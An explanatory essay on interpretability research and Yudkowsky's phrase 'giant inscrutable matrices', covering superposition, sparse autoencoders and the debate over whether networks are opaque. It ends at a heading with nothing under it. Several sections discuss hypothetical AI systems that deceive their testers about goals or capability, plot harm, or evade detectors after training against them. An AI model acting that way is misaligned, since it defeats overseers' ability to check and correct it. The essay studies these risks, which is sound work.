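# "Giant inscrutable matrices": what the phrase says about neural networks, and whether interpretability research has made it obsolete

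## What are the matrices in a language model, and why can't people read them directly?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, uses the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" for neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He means that nobody knows what goes on inside them. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal numbers, and people disagree about how far their work has made the phrase obsolete. To follow the disagreement, it helps to know what the matrices are and why they can be hard to read even though anyone can inspect every number in them.

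A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Neural networks use matrices to turn one list of numbers (a vector) into another. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0, 1) and (−1, 3, 0) turns the vector (1, 2, 4) into (6, 5). Each output number comes from multiplying one row by the vector, entry by entry, and adding the results. The top row gives 2 + 0 + 4 = 6, and the bottom row gives −1 + 6 + 0 = 5. People call the matrix's entries weights because each one sets how heavily one input number counts towards one output number.

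A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In a large model these vectors are thousands of numbers long. They then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer does two jobs and adds the results to the vector it received. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens: the layer multiplies the vectors by matrices, compares the products to get a score for each earlier token, and mixes in material from those tokens in proportion to the scores. After that a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it longer, replaces every negative number with zero, and multiplies by another matrix that brings it back to its old length. With h for the vector, the MLP step is

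h → h + W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are the matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets, and ReLU is the name of the zeroing rule (many models use a smoother variant). The zeroing looks trivial, but without it the two matrices would collapse into a single one and the MLP could do much less. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a next token by those scores, appends it to the text and runs again.

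The matrices contain the network's weights, which stay the same whatever the user types. While processing an input, the network also produces temporary numbers called activations, which differ from prompt to prompt.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, developers start with random values and have the model predict the next word in snippets of real text. For each weight, the training program uses calculus to determine whether a tiny increase or decrease would have made the right word more likely, then shifts the weight in that direction. It does this trillions of times, to billions or even trillions of weights. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers, or by rewarding answers that score well, and this also changes the weights through small automatic adjustments.

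### Everything is visible, but not everything is understood

When people say "we understand neural networks", or that we don't, a lot depends on which object they have in mind.

At least the people who build a language model know its architecture and training procedure in full. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a script that trains and runs a small language model in plain Python, with no specialist software. *The Illustrated MicroGPT*, a walkthrough of the code, quotes him on getting it down to 200 lines. An annotated edition, *microgpt.py*, presents the file as the complete algorithm and says everything else is for efficiency. This slightly overstates the case, since commercial models vary the layers and add stages of training, but people also designed and documented those changes.

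Anyone who has the file can print every weight in a model, but will learn almost nothing from the printout. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, the essayist Gyges explains that Claude wrote a poem about bees because Gyges asked for one and the training data contained both poems and bees, but Gyges has no idea how the matrices produced that poem. Size is only part of the problem. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention a small transformer trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers recognised the method only in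 retrospect.

Activations are just as visible as weights, and researchers have made more progress with them. They can record every activation on a given prompt, which Quanta Magazine likens to having an electrode on each neuron of a brain. They can also overwrite activations, or copy them from one prompt into the network's processing of another, and watch how the output changes. Critics of Yudkowsky's phrase mostly cite methods that work on activations. Sharkey and colleagues count this as a limitation of the field, because the mechanisms that act on the activations are in the weights. Researchers can find that a layer holds the concept "Paris" without knowing how the network put it there.

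### Why one neuron rarely means one thing

Activations are hard to read one neuron at a time because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A neuron here is one position in the lengthened vector inside an MLP. Some neurons do match a single concept, such as dogs or the colour red, particularly in networks that process images. In large language models such neurons seem to be rare, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in an image network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic.

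Part of the explanation is geometric. Suppose a layer stores two concepts along perpendicular lines at 45 degrees to two neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the concepts are separate and a rotation would recover them. The axes have no special status in the main vector that runs from layer to layer. One could rotate that vector, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and have a model with the same behaviour but different numbers. Inside the MLP, the zeroing rule acts on each neuron separately, which creates some pressure during training for concepts to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that the axes come from the architecture and the concepts' directions from training, so the two need not match.

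Mixed neurons can also lower a network's loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network gets that case exactly right but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires in two, every guess is between two words and the average loss drops to about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to two situations.

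For these reasons, researchers mostly look for directions instead of neurons. A direction is a pattern across many activations, written as a vector, that may stand for a concept. To measure how strongly it is present, researchers multiply the activations by the direction entry by entry and add up the products. The best-known early evidence came from vectors for single words: subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Barez and colleagues list counterexamples to the idea that concepts correspond to directions, and treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

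### Three concepts in two dimensions

If each concept had a direction perpendicular to all the others, someone with a list of the directions could read off the concepts without error. But a space can have only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. Superposition means storing more concepts than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

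The smallest interesting case has three concepts and two dimensions. Say the concepts are French text, dogs and law (an invented trio), and give them directions at 120 degrees to one another:

- French: (1, 0)
- dogs: (−1/2, √3/2)
- law: (−1/2, −√3/2)

When several concepts are active, their vectors add. The readout for a concept is the sum of products just described.

| Active concepts | Activations | Readouts (French, dogs, law) | After zeroing negatives |
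|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dogs | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only French is active, the other two readouts should be zero but are −1/2. Researchers call this spillover "interference". It does no harm here because both errors are negative and the zeroing rule removes them, so two numbers are enough to read all three concepts correctly.

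The reading gets worse when French and dogs are active together, because each concept reduces the other's reading to half strength. A French detector with a threshold of 0.6 would catch French text on its own but miss French text about dogs. The combined vector is also the exact opposite of the law direction, so someone who knew only that direction might conclude that the network was representing "the reverse of law" rather than French and dogs. When all three concepts are equally active, their vectors cancel, which gives the same result as an input with none of them. No method of reading the vector can tell those two inputs apart.

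Crowding therefore causes little interference as long as concepts are rarely active together. If each of the three is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000. If each is active on half of all inputs, that happens half the time. Elhage and colleagues tested this trade-off by training tiny networks to compress five concepts of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were always active, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, they stored all five, in a pentagon. Comparable networks without the final zeroing rule never stored more concepts than they had dimensions.

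Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which greatly helps to keep overlaps small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a classical lower limit on the largest overlap between any two of N directions in m dimensions, √((N − m) / (m(N − 1))). For three directions in a plane the limit is 1/2, so no arrangement is better than the 120-degree one. For ten thousand directions in a thousand dimensions it is about 0.03. Small overlaps can still add up. A hundred other active concepts, each overlapping by 0.03, could shift a readout by 3 if their effects all had the same sign, or by about 0.3 if the signs were random.

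The same crowding makes the weights hard to read. Suppose the next matrix has a weight of 2 on the first of the two numbers above. That weight contributes +2 when the text is French, −1 when it mentions dogs and −1 when it concerns law. A reader can't tell from the 2 alone which of those effects helped to lower the loss in training, or whether other weights cancel the rest. To interpret a weight, researchers first need to know which concepts it connects.

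It is uncertain how far all this applies to large models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise without it. The worked example also began with a known list of directions, whereas in a trained network researchers have to estimate the directions without knowing how many there are. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions.

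### A ladder of understanding

Claims to understand something inside a network vary widely in strength. Shi and colleagues grade them on six levels, but a four-level scale is enough for the argument over Yudkowsky's phrase. Higher levels generally require more evidence, but one level doesn't always imply another. For example, engineers can sometimes change a behaviour that nobody can explain.

1. Detecting a concept. Someone can tell from the activations, better than by guessing, that the concept is present. A good detector doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, and a poor one doesn't prove that the concept is absent. Shi and colleagues work through two concepts that share a single number, one as +1 and the other as −1. The best purely linear readout never captures more than half the variation in either. A readout with the zeroing rule captures about 99% when each concept is active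 1% of the time.

2. Changing behaviour by altering the concept. Someone adds or removes the direction while the model runs, and the output shifts as predicted. This is evidence that the direction matters, though perhaps not that it is the only one that does. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal: a single direction can push a model towards or away from refusing requests, while other structures that also bear on refusal remain unidentified.

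3. Explaining a computation. Someone can lay out the steps from input to output, and the account correctly predicts what happens in cases that played no part in building it. Partial success is common at this step. An analysis may find a component that retrieves a fact about Paris and overlook other routes by which the network reaches the same answer.

4. Guaranteeing that the analysis has missed nothing relevant. This is what a developer would need in order to say that a model will never, for instance, deliberately deceive its users. Elhage and colleagues saw the most promising route to such a claim in listing every concept that a network represents, so that one could check the whole list. Superposition is the main obstacle they identified. If each neuron stood for one concept, the list of neurons would be the list of concepts, and with superposition there is no such list to start from.

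## What did Yudkowsky mean by "giant inscrutable matrices"?

Yudkowsky uses the phrase in his argument that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. He expects companies to build such AI and thinks nobody knows how to give it goals that people would want. A developer who could look inside the system and see its plans would at least get a warning. The phrase expresses his view that developers can't do this. He also argues that looking inside wouldn't be enough.

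### How the wording developed

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from invited guests in an online chat about AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), contains several close variants of the phrase, in an exchange about mathematical proof with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro suggested that computers should refuse to run an AI program until they had checked a proof that it would stay within safe limits. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't see how to prove anything useful about a system built on "enormous inscrutable floating-point vectors". (Floating-point is the format in which computers store numbers with fractional parts.) Omohundro pointed out that programmers can already prove limits on the errors in floating-point computations, typically with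 about twice as much computation. Yudkowsky answered that such errors were never the danger, and that proving a limit on them doesn't show what a mind is trying to do in the world.

In the same chat he predicted that Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, would get "far too little done far too late". He said that when a dangerous AI arrives, researchers will be able to point to an interesting pattern in the attention of layer 47, but they will need to know whether the AI is plotting to kill them. He also praised Olah as exceptional for at least working towards something important, in a field where he considered most of the work fake, pointless or predictable.

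The exact words "giant inscrutable matrices" go back at least to June 2022, when Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. The essay is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. Item 25 repeats the contrast he had drawn when discussing Olah, but with "matrices and tensors" in place of vectors. (A tensor is a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions.) Strictly, the matrices hold weights and the vectors hold activations, but Yudkowsky doesn't seem to intend a distinction.

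He also used the phrase in a 2023 podcast interview, published as Bankless' *Full Transcript*, when explaining why ChatGPT didn't worry him. He argued that training had pushed the model very hard to predict what a person would write next, so where it still failed, the missing abilities were probably not "in the giant inscrutable matrices". He thinks it is reasonable to infer what the matrices contain from behaviour in this way when a system is weak, but not when it might try to mislead its testers.

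Yudkowsky changed the wording to "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers" for a general audience in his March 2023 TIME article, where the phrase had become part of a case for building AI some other way. He wrote that surviving the creation of something much smarter than people would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and probably a kind of AI not composed of such arrays. Less than a week later, the writer 1a3orn noted in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that the phrase had become common on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, and argued against it.

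Yudkowsky calls the matrices inscrutable, but he believes people could understand them in principle. Near the start of *AGI Ruin*, he writes that none of the difficulties on his list are impossible in principle, and that people could solve them with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He compares the solutions to ReLU, the zeroing rule, which works much better than the more complicated and fragile function that most neural networks used for decades. He suspects that equally simple ideas would make AI safe, but expects that nobody will find them in time.

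### Five claims in four items

Items 25, 26, 27 and 33 of the essay deal with looking inside AI systems. Between them they make five claims:

- (a) We don't know what happens inside the networks.
- (b) What we do know doesn't answer whether a system is planning harm.
- (c) Knowing wouldn't by itself let us build a safe system.
- (d) Training against a detector of bad thoughts also selects for bad thoughts that the detector can't see.
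- (e) The contents may be alien, so that we wouldn't understand them even if we could see them.

Progress in interpretability could overturn one of these and leave the others standing, so it's worth asking of each what would refute it.

### Item 25: what researchers know

Item 25 starts with the claim that we have "no idea" what is going on inside the matrices (a). If this is taken literally, a single well-established finding about a network's internals would refute it, and critics say researchers had such findings before Yudkowsky wrote the essay. Read more charitably, the claim is that researchers understand only a tiny part of what happens. To refute that, they would need explanations that cover a large share of what a capable model does and predict its behaviour in new cases. Yudkowsky doesn't say in the essay how much understanding would make "no idea" false, so people can agree about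 every experimental result and still disagree about the claim.

In the item's second sentence, Yudkowsky makes a narrower claim (b), that graphs of where a layer is focusing its attention don't help if the question is whether the system was planning to kill us. Attention scores are easy to plot because the model computes them explicitly. A plot might show that a layer drew heavily on the word "Paris" while processing a later word, but it wouldn't show what the network did with that information, let alone what it was aiming at.

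Yudkowsky argues in two nearby items that developers cannot answer the question by watching what the system does. In item 17 he writes that good behaviour in training could come from a system with bad goals that is deliberately fooling its developers. In item 31 he adds that a system which understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive, including about how smart it is. If he is right, behavioural tests are least reliable for the systems that most need testing, and developers have to look inside.

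A good detector of harmful plans would refute (b). To show that they had one, researchers could give a second team some models with hidden harmful goals and some without, not revealing which were which. The second team would have to tell them apart by examining their internals, with few misses and few false alarms. It would also have to succeed with models that try to conceal their goals, and with kinds of plan that the detector's designers hadn't anticipated.

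Detecting plotting wouldn't require much general understanding of the network. A smoke alarm works without a theory of combustion, and a detector might likewise pick up a reliable sign of plotting in a network that researchers mostly don't understand. Conversely, researchers might explain how a model rhymes, translates and recalls capital cities, and still be unable to tell whether it is planning harm.

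Yudkowsky says in the essay that he would accept a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that he isn't talking about "provable" safety. By that standard, a detector with a known, moderate error rate could be very useful, provided the error rate still applied to systems much smarter than the ones used to measure it.

### Item 26: knowing about a plan and preventing it

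Yudkowsky gives two reasons why researchers might not save anyone even if they could read a system well enough to see that it was planning to kill people (c).

One is competition. If Google's lab DeepMind refused to run the system, Facebook AI Research might build its own and destroy the world two years later. Humanity would then merely die "with more dignity", a phrase he also uses in the 2021 chat for slightly improving one's position while still expecting to lose.

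The other, technical reason is that finding a harmful plan in a medium-strength system doesn't show anyone how to build a stronger system without one. Item 17 helps explain why. Training adjusts the weights based on the model's outputs, and Yudkowsky says there is no general method for putting a chosen property inside the model or verifying that it is there. Developers who found such a plan could discard the model and train another, but they wouldn't necessarily know what to change.

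Results could count against the technical reason. For example, developers might find a harmful goal in a model, trace it to part of the training, change that part, and then find no such goal in a more capable successor. If this worked for several generations of models in a row, it would be decent evidence that reading a system helps people build a safe one.

Yudkowsky would probably answer that all those models were too weak to kill anyone. He expects some problems to appear for the first time in systems that are already dangerous, where developers can't learn from a failure because nobody survives it. This makes (c) very hard to refute before such systems exist. It is also a reason to be somewhat wary of (c), because the claim could be false and still go unrefuted until then.

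No discovery about neural networks could by itself settle the claim about competition, because the claim depends on what other companies and governments do. An enforceable agreement that stopped the second company would refute it. If researchers could clearly read a murderous plan in a real system, such an agreement might be easier to reach. Item 26 doesn't discuss this possibility.

### Item 27: training against a detector

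If researchers had a detector of harmful thoughts, an obvious next step would be to penalise the model during training whenever the detector found one. Yudkowsky warns that this produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts "that are harder to detect" (d).

The simplest version involves only selection. Suppose a company trains 1,000 models, 100 of which have harmful plans (the numbers are invented). Its detector flags 90 of those 100 and no harmless models. The company deletes the flagged models and keeps the other 910, 10 of which have harmful plans. This is an improvement, since the share of harmful models has fallen from 10% to about 1.1%. But the detector flags none of the remaining models, so running it again would achieve nothing. A company that had forgotten how it chose the models might take the lack of flags as proof of safety.

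Training changes the model, so it can do more than select. If a network represents a harmful plan as the direction (1, 0) in a two-number layer, a detector that measures that direction gives a reading of 1. Training can reduce the reading to 0 by removing the plan, or by moving the plan to (0, 1) and adjusting the next layer's weights to read it from there. In the second case, the network computes the same thing as before, but the detector no longer registers the plan. Which happens probably depends on how easily training can make each change, and on whether the plan helps the model score well in other ways.

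To refute (d), researchers could take models known to have a harmful trait, train them against one detector, and then examine them with a second method that wasn't used in the training. If the trait had almost always disappeared, rather than become hidden from the first detector, the warning would be much weaker. Yudkowsky says that training against a detector "partially" removes the trait and "partially" hides it, so the disagreement is over the proportions.

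Developers can also partly avoid the problem by keeping the detector out of training and using it only as an alarm. But if they responded to the alarm by retraining the model repeatedly until it stopped, they would still be selecting for models that evade the detector, though more weakly than if they had included its readings in the training penalty.

### Item 33: alien contents

The last of the four items is about what people would find if they could read the matrices. Yudkowsky writes that nobody knows what GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is thinking, both because the matrices are opaque and because their contents are "very likely, incredibly alien" and wouldn't translate well into human thinking (e).

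He offers little evidence for this in the item itself, though the previous item gives some support. There he argues that words expose only a surface layer of human thought, so a model that learns from human text has no access to the underlying parts and can't simply copy them. This is a good reason not to assume that a model which writes like a person also thinks like one, but people might still be able to follow whatever the model does instead.

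One small network did modular addition with waves, which is not how people normally do arithmetic, yet researchers could explain the method to others once they had recognised it. An unfamiliar method may therefore be fully explainable, at least in a tiny network doing a task that people understand. Claim (e) holds only if networks have contents that stay incomprehensible after researchers have studied them properly.

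Yudkowsky's claim would be hard to defend if human concepts turned out to account for most of what a capable model computes, particularly when it plans. A long list of recognisable concepts found inside the model would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers who search for human concepts will tend to find those and miss the rest. The better test is to remove everything that people can't interpret and measure how much of the model's ability remains. Even that result would apply only to the models tested, and Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with later, much smarter ones.

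### The Deep Blue standard

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Its online supplement contains the clearest statement of what Yudkowsky would count as understanding a machine. The page *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* answers "No" and compares today's AI with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov.

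According to the supplement, Deep Blue's engineers could have said what every number in the program meant, including those it produced while running. They could also have said that each number meant nothing else, and predicted with some confidence how changing it would change the program's play. They knew this because they had put the parts there for a purpose. Interpretability researchers usually have something much vaguer, such as evidence that a certain number is related to a certain concept. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to biochemists who think that a protein may be implicated in Parkinson's disease.

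They also distinguish understanding at the right level from understanding at too low a level. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds doesn't want to hear about quantum fields, even though physics in some sense explains the whole car. Similarly, a person can know all about weights, activations and training and still be baffled when a model does something unexpected.

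Meeting the Deep Blue standard for a language model would require knowing the complete meaning of each of its billions of weights, and of each activation on every prompt. Answering the question in item 25 requires far less. A developer might find out that a model is planning harm while most of its numbers remain unexplained, just as doctors can diagnose an infection without knowing what every molecule in the body is doing.

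Meeting the standard also wouldn't let people foresee everything a system does. Deep Blue's engineers couldn't predict all of its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov without it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in item 28 of *AGI Ruin*, where he says people can't check all the options a smarter system considers. But the engineers did know that Deep Blue's goal was to win at chess, because they had written that goal into the program themselves. For Yudkowsky's purposes, this is probably the most important difference between Deep Blue and a language model.

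Yudkowsky and Soares say that all interpretability work so far has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's builders had, though they admit they didn't calculate this. In the supplement, they also guess that interpretability has made only 1/50 to 1/5,000 of the progress needed to deal with AI's main problems. That range spans a factor of a hundred, so we can learn little from it except that they think the field has a very long way to go.

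### Yudkowsky's support for interpretability research

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless call themselves fans of interpretability research in the supplement. They say that about ten years earlier, they told a major philanthropic foundation that it should spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could work out how. They thought that established researchers could move into the field easily, and that a funder could tell good work from bad more easily than in MIRI's own area. The foundation didn't spend the money, but Yudkowsky and Soares would still recommend it. They guessed that in early 2025, interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as the effort to make AI more capable.

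They also describe a demonstration that made Yudkowsky applaud. Many chatbots at the time answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had recorded which sentences and words most strongly activated each position inside Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the researchers asked Llama which number was bigger, the summaries linked some of the most active positions to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. The researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, and the model gave the right answer.

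Yudkowsky had never before seen anyone fix a language model's mistake by finding an influence inside its numbers and removing it. The fix is a good example of changing behaviour by altering a concept, with at least a partial explanation of what went wrong. But he also remarks that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line Python program, and that knowing something about what millions of positions relate to isn't the same as knowing everything about what one of them means.

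## Why do critics say the phrase is out of date, and what do its defenders reply?

Critics and defenders of the phrase mostly accept the same experimental results. Critics say these results show that "inscrutable" is no longer true, while defenders reply that researchers understand parts of a network but most of it remains opaque. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of a network researchers must understand before "inscrutable" stops being accurate.

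### Reading some concepts

The critics' main argument has two premises:

1. If a network is inscrutable, nobody can read anything in it.
2. Researchers have read concepts in networks, and have changed the networks' behaviour by altering those concepts.

If both are true, networks aren't inscrutable.

Jay Hack's essay *LLMs are not the black box you were promised* (2026) is a popular statement of the second premise. He summarises work in which Anthropic researchers trained a second network to break a model's activity into components that match recognisable concepts, such as "Texas" and "the Olympics". When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the component for Dallas activated the one for Texas, which activated the one for Austin. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives an example of researchers altering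 a concept. They amplified the component for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's models, and the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which suggests that the component is related to the bridge.

Hack claims only that this is "in some ways" the most insight anyone has extracted from a model, which could be true even if the total were small. One reader on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, objected that researchers had known about readable concepts since BERT, a language model from 2018. Hack, posting as _jayhack_, replied that he had meant to give an overview of some ideas that are working, not a literature review. If the reader is right, the phrase was never literally true, so "out of date" is a slightly odd complaint.

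Defenders reject the first premise because researchers could recognise many concepts in a network and still be unable to follow what it does with them. Similarly, a traveller who knows fifty words of Hungarian might pick out "train" and "tomorrow" from a conversation but not know what the speakers are planning.

Critics can fairly reply that Yudkowsky wrote "no idea", not "very little idea". But most of his argument would still hold if he corrected this, because it depends mainly on claim (b), that what researchers know doesn't tell them whether a system is planning harm. To refute that claim, critics would need to show that the readable concepts include the ones that would reveal such a plan. Finding concepts for cities and bridges is only weak evidence that they do.

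### Could anyone write it by hand?

Readers of LessWrong argued over the same point in 2023. One commenter said that Yudkowsky repeatedly claimed to have no idea what goes on in AI, and that he must know this was untrue because several papers had partly explained how networks work and how to control them. Another comment was that if he finds the existing research unhelpful, he should say so rather than talk as though it didn't exist.

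A defender replied that Yudkowsky had claimed only that "we know nothing about the internals", not that "nobody has made any progress". As evidence for the first claim, the defender said that nobody could write by hand the algorithms that large models have learned. People say that nobody knows how the brain works for much the same reason, even though neuroscience exists.

One commenter replied that, by this standard, people would have no knowledge of most things. The commenter knew a lot about the video game *Borderlands 3*, and could even edit its saved games, but couldn't have made the game, even with a team. Neuroscientists can't build a brain either. Checking or using something can be much easier than producing it.

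This shows that people can fail the test and still know a fair amount. But the game is a slightly awkward example, because its developers wrote it and could presumably explain any part of it. No one has that kind of knowledge of a large language model. Another defender struggled to think of any technology that people had built and understood less. That claim is comparative, so it can be true even if people know something about how the models work.

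The test is also more useful when applied to parts of a network. Researchers could write out the wave-based method that a small network learned for modular addition, so they understand that piece well. Nobody can write a program that converses as Claude does without training it. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that the researchers in Transluce's 9.11 demonstration fixed a mistake but came no closer to explaining how language models talk like people, which no AI could do for decades.

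One participant asked whether people should have stopped developing transistors because nobody understood exactly how they worked. Someone answered that engineers had needed a good idea of how transistors might work to make them. Someone else said that one important effect had still taken about five years to understand. So people can sometimes use a technology safely before they fully understand it. But they can survive a faulty transistor and learn from the mistake, whereas Yudkowsky fears that a faulty AI would kill them.

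### Having the weights and understanding them

Another criticism starts from the fact that developers can see and change every number in a network. In their late 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose called neural networks "white boxes" because developers can analyse and manipulate their internals at almost no cost. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to the response *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

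Soares took this as a claim about understanding. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), he replied that there is a huge gap between having the weights and knowing what's going on inside them. He sees access to the weights as a reason for hope, but thinks the slow pace of interpretability research undermines it. Another reader compared the developers to someone who could easily take a suitcase full of money from a dumpster but walks past, not knowing it's there.

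Pope answered that Soares had misunderstood, and that the argument had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He and Belrose were talking about training, which adjusts the weights directly. Pope thinks this gives developers much better control than treating the system as a sealed box would, even if they have no idea how it works inside. Belrose similarly contrasted training with carrot-and-stick incentives and carefully worded prompts.

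Pope and Belrose are therefore disputing how much it matters whether anyone can read the matrices, and the essay isn't evidence that anyone can. If training reliably gives a system the goals its developers want, the developers have less need to look inside and check. Yudkowsky denies in item 17 that training does this. Better methods of reading networks wouldn't by themselves settle who is right, although they might help people check what training had produced.

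Soares also expects that, although people could eventually understand networks well enough to make them safe, they would first learn how to make them more capable, for example by noticing that a network does the same work twice. Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, gives some support for this in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), though he is defending the field. He lists several cases where studying networks led to better ones, including the discovery of "induction heads", attention components that continue repeated patterns, which helped researchers design better models of another type. On safety, he says the field hasn't come close to its goal and that he has no success story to point to.

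### The argument from error rates

Defenders can grant that the methods work and argue from how often they fail:

1. Methods for reading networks make errors and leave things out.
2. People often can't tell which readings are wrong, or what is missing.
3. The errors and gaps may include the things that matter most, such as a plan to deceive.

They conclude from this that networks remain substantially opaque. The strength of the argument depends on which errors they mean, because the term refers to at least two different quantities.

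Detection error measures how often a detector is wrong about one chosen concept. Suppose a detector checks a million conversations for lies, and 100 of them contain one (all the numbers here are invented). It catches 95 of the lies, but it also gives a false alarm on 1% of the honest conversations, which is 9,999 of them. Although the detector misses only 5 lies, fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are correct.

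Reconstruction error is the part of a layer's activations that methods such as sparse autoencoders fail to reproduce when they try to rewrite all of the activations as a sum of items from a list. A small error can still leave out something important. Suppose the activations are (10, 1), where the first number tracks the topic of the conversation and the second is 1 if the model is lying. Error is commonly measured by squares, so a method that returns (10, 0) loses 1 part in 101, or about 1%, but that includes all the information about lying. A method that returns (7, 1) loses 9 parts in 101, or about 9%, but keeps that information.

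So a method can miss every lie even if its reconstruction error is tiny, and catch every lie even if the error is larger. A detector that reads only the second number has no reconstruction error, because it doesn't reconstruct anything. A claim that interpretability methods are "wrong 9% of the time" is hard to interpret without knowing what was measured.

Amodei gives a different figure, for how many of a model's concepts have been found. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. That would mean researchers had found at most about 3%. These were probably among the more common concepts, so they would account for more than 3% of the model's activity on ordinary text. But the other 97% matter more to anyone worried about rare events, such as a model plotting against its developers.

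It also matters whether the errors are random. If a detector misses one lie in twenty, independently each time, it will almost certainly catch a model that lies a hundred times. But if it always misses the same kind of lie, it may never catch a model that tells only that kind, even if its average error rate is just as low. An average error rate measured on ordinary text doesn't distinguish these cases, so it is weak evidence for either side.

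Critics might answer that doctors use scans with known error rates without concluding that the human body is inscrutable. Amodei similarly hopes for an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, which developers would use alongside other methods. He expects errors but wants them to be rare enough to tolerate. The main difference from medicine is that a network, unlike a tumour, might learn to evade detection if its developers trained it against their own detector, as Yudkowsky warns in claim (d).

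### Andreessen Horowitz and the "resolved" black box

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden an open letter opposing some proposals for regulating AI. The signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta. According to the letter, recent advances had "resolved" the "black box" problem, which is that people can't see the logic behind a model's conclusions. The firm made the same claim in written evidence to the UK Parliament. Martin Casado, one of its partners, repeated it to a US Senate forum on 6 December, writing in the *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that the industry had "now solved this problem".

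Casado was defending open-source AI, arguing that thousands of people can search open code for flaws. This works for ordinary software because programmers can read the code. But an open language model consists mostly of weights, which nobody can check in that way. So his argument carries over to AI models only if someone has solved the black-box problem.

Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", though he didn't care much about the issue. When people pressed Casado, he acknowledged that it wasn't true. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *Lies and deception* (2024) that Casado still had the claim pinned to his Twitter profile several months later. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far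 as they know, nobody has corrected the record with either government.

Hack, for one, claims much less, so it would be unfair to hold this against every critic of Yudkowsky's phrase. But the episode shows why defenders worry about the word "solved". Lawmakers who believed the problem was solved might reasonably have decided they didn't need rules about systems nobody understands.

### What people in the field say

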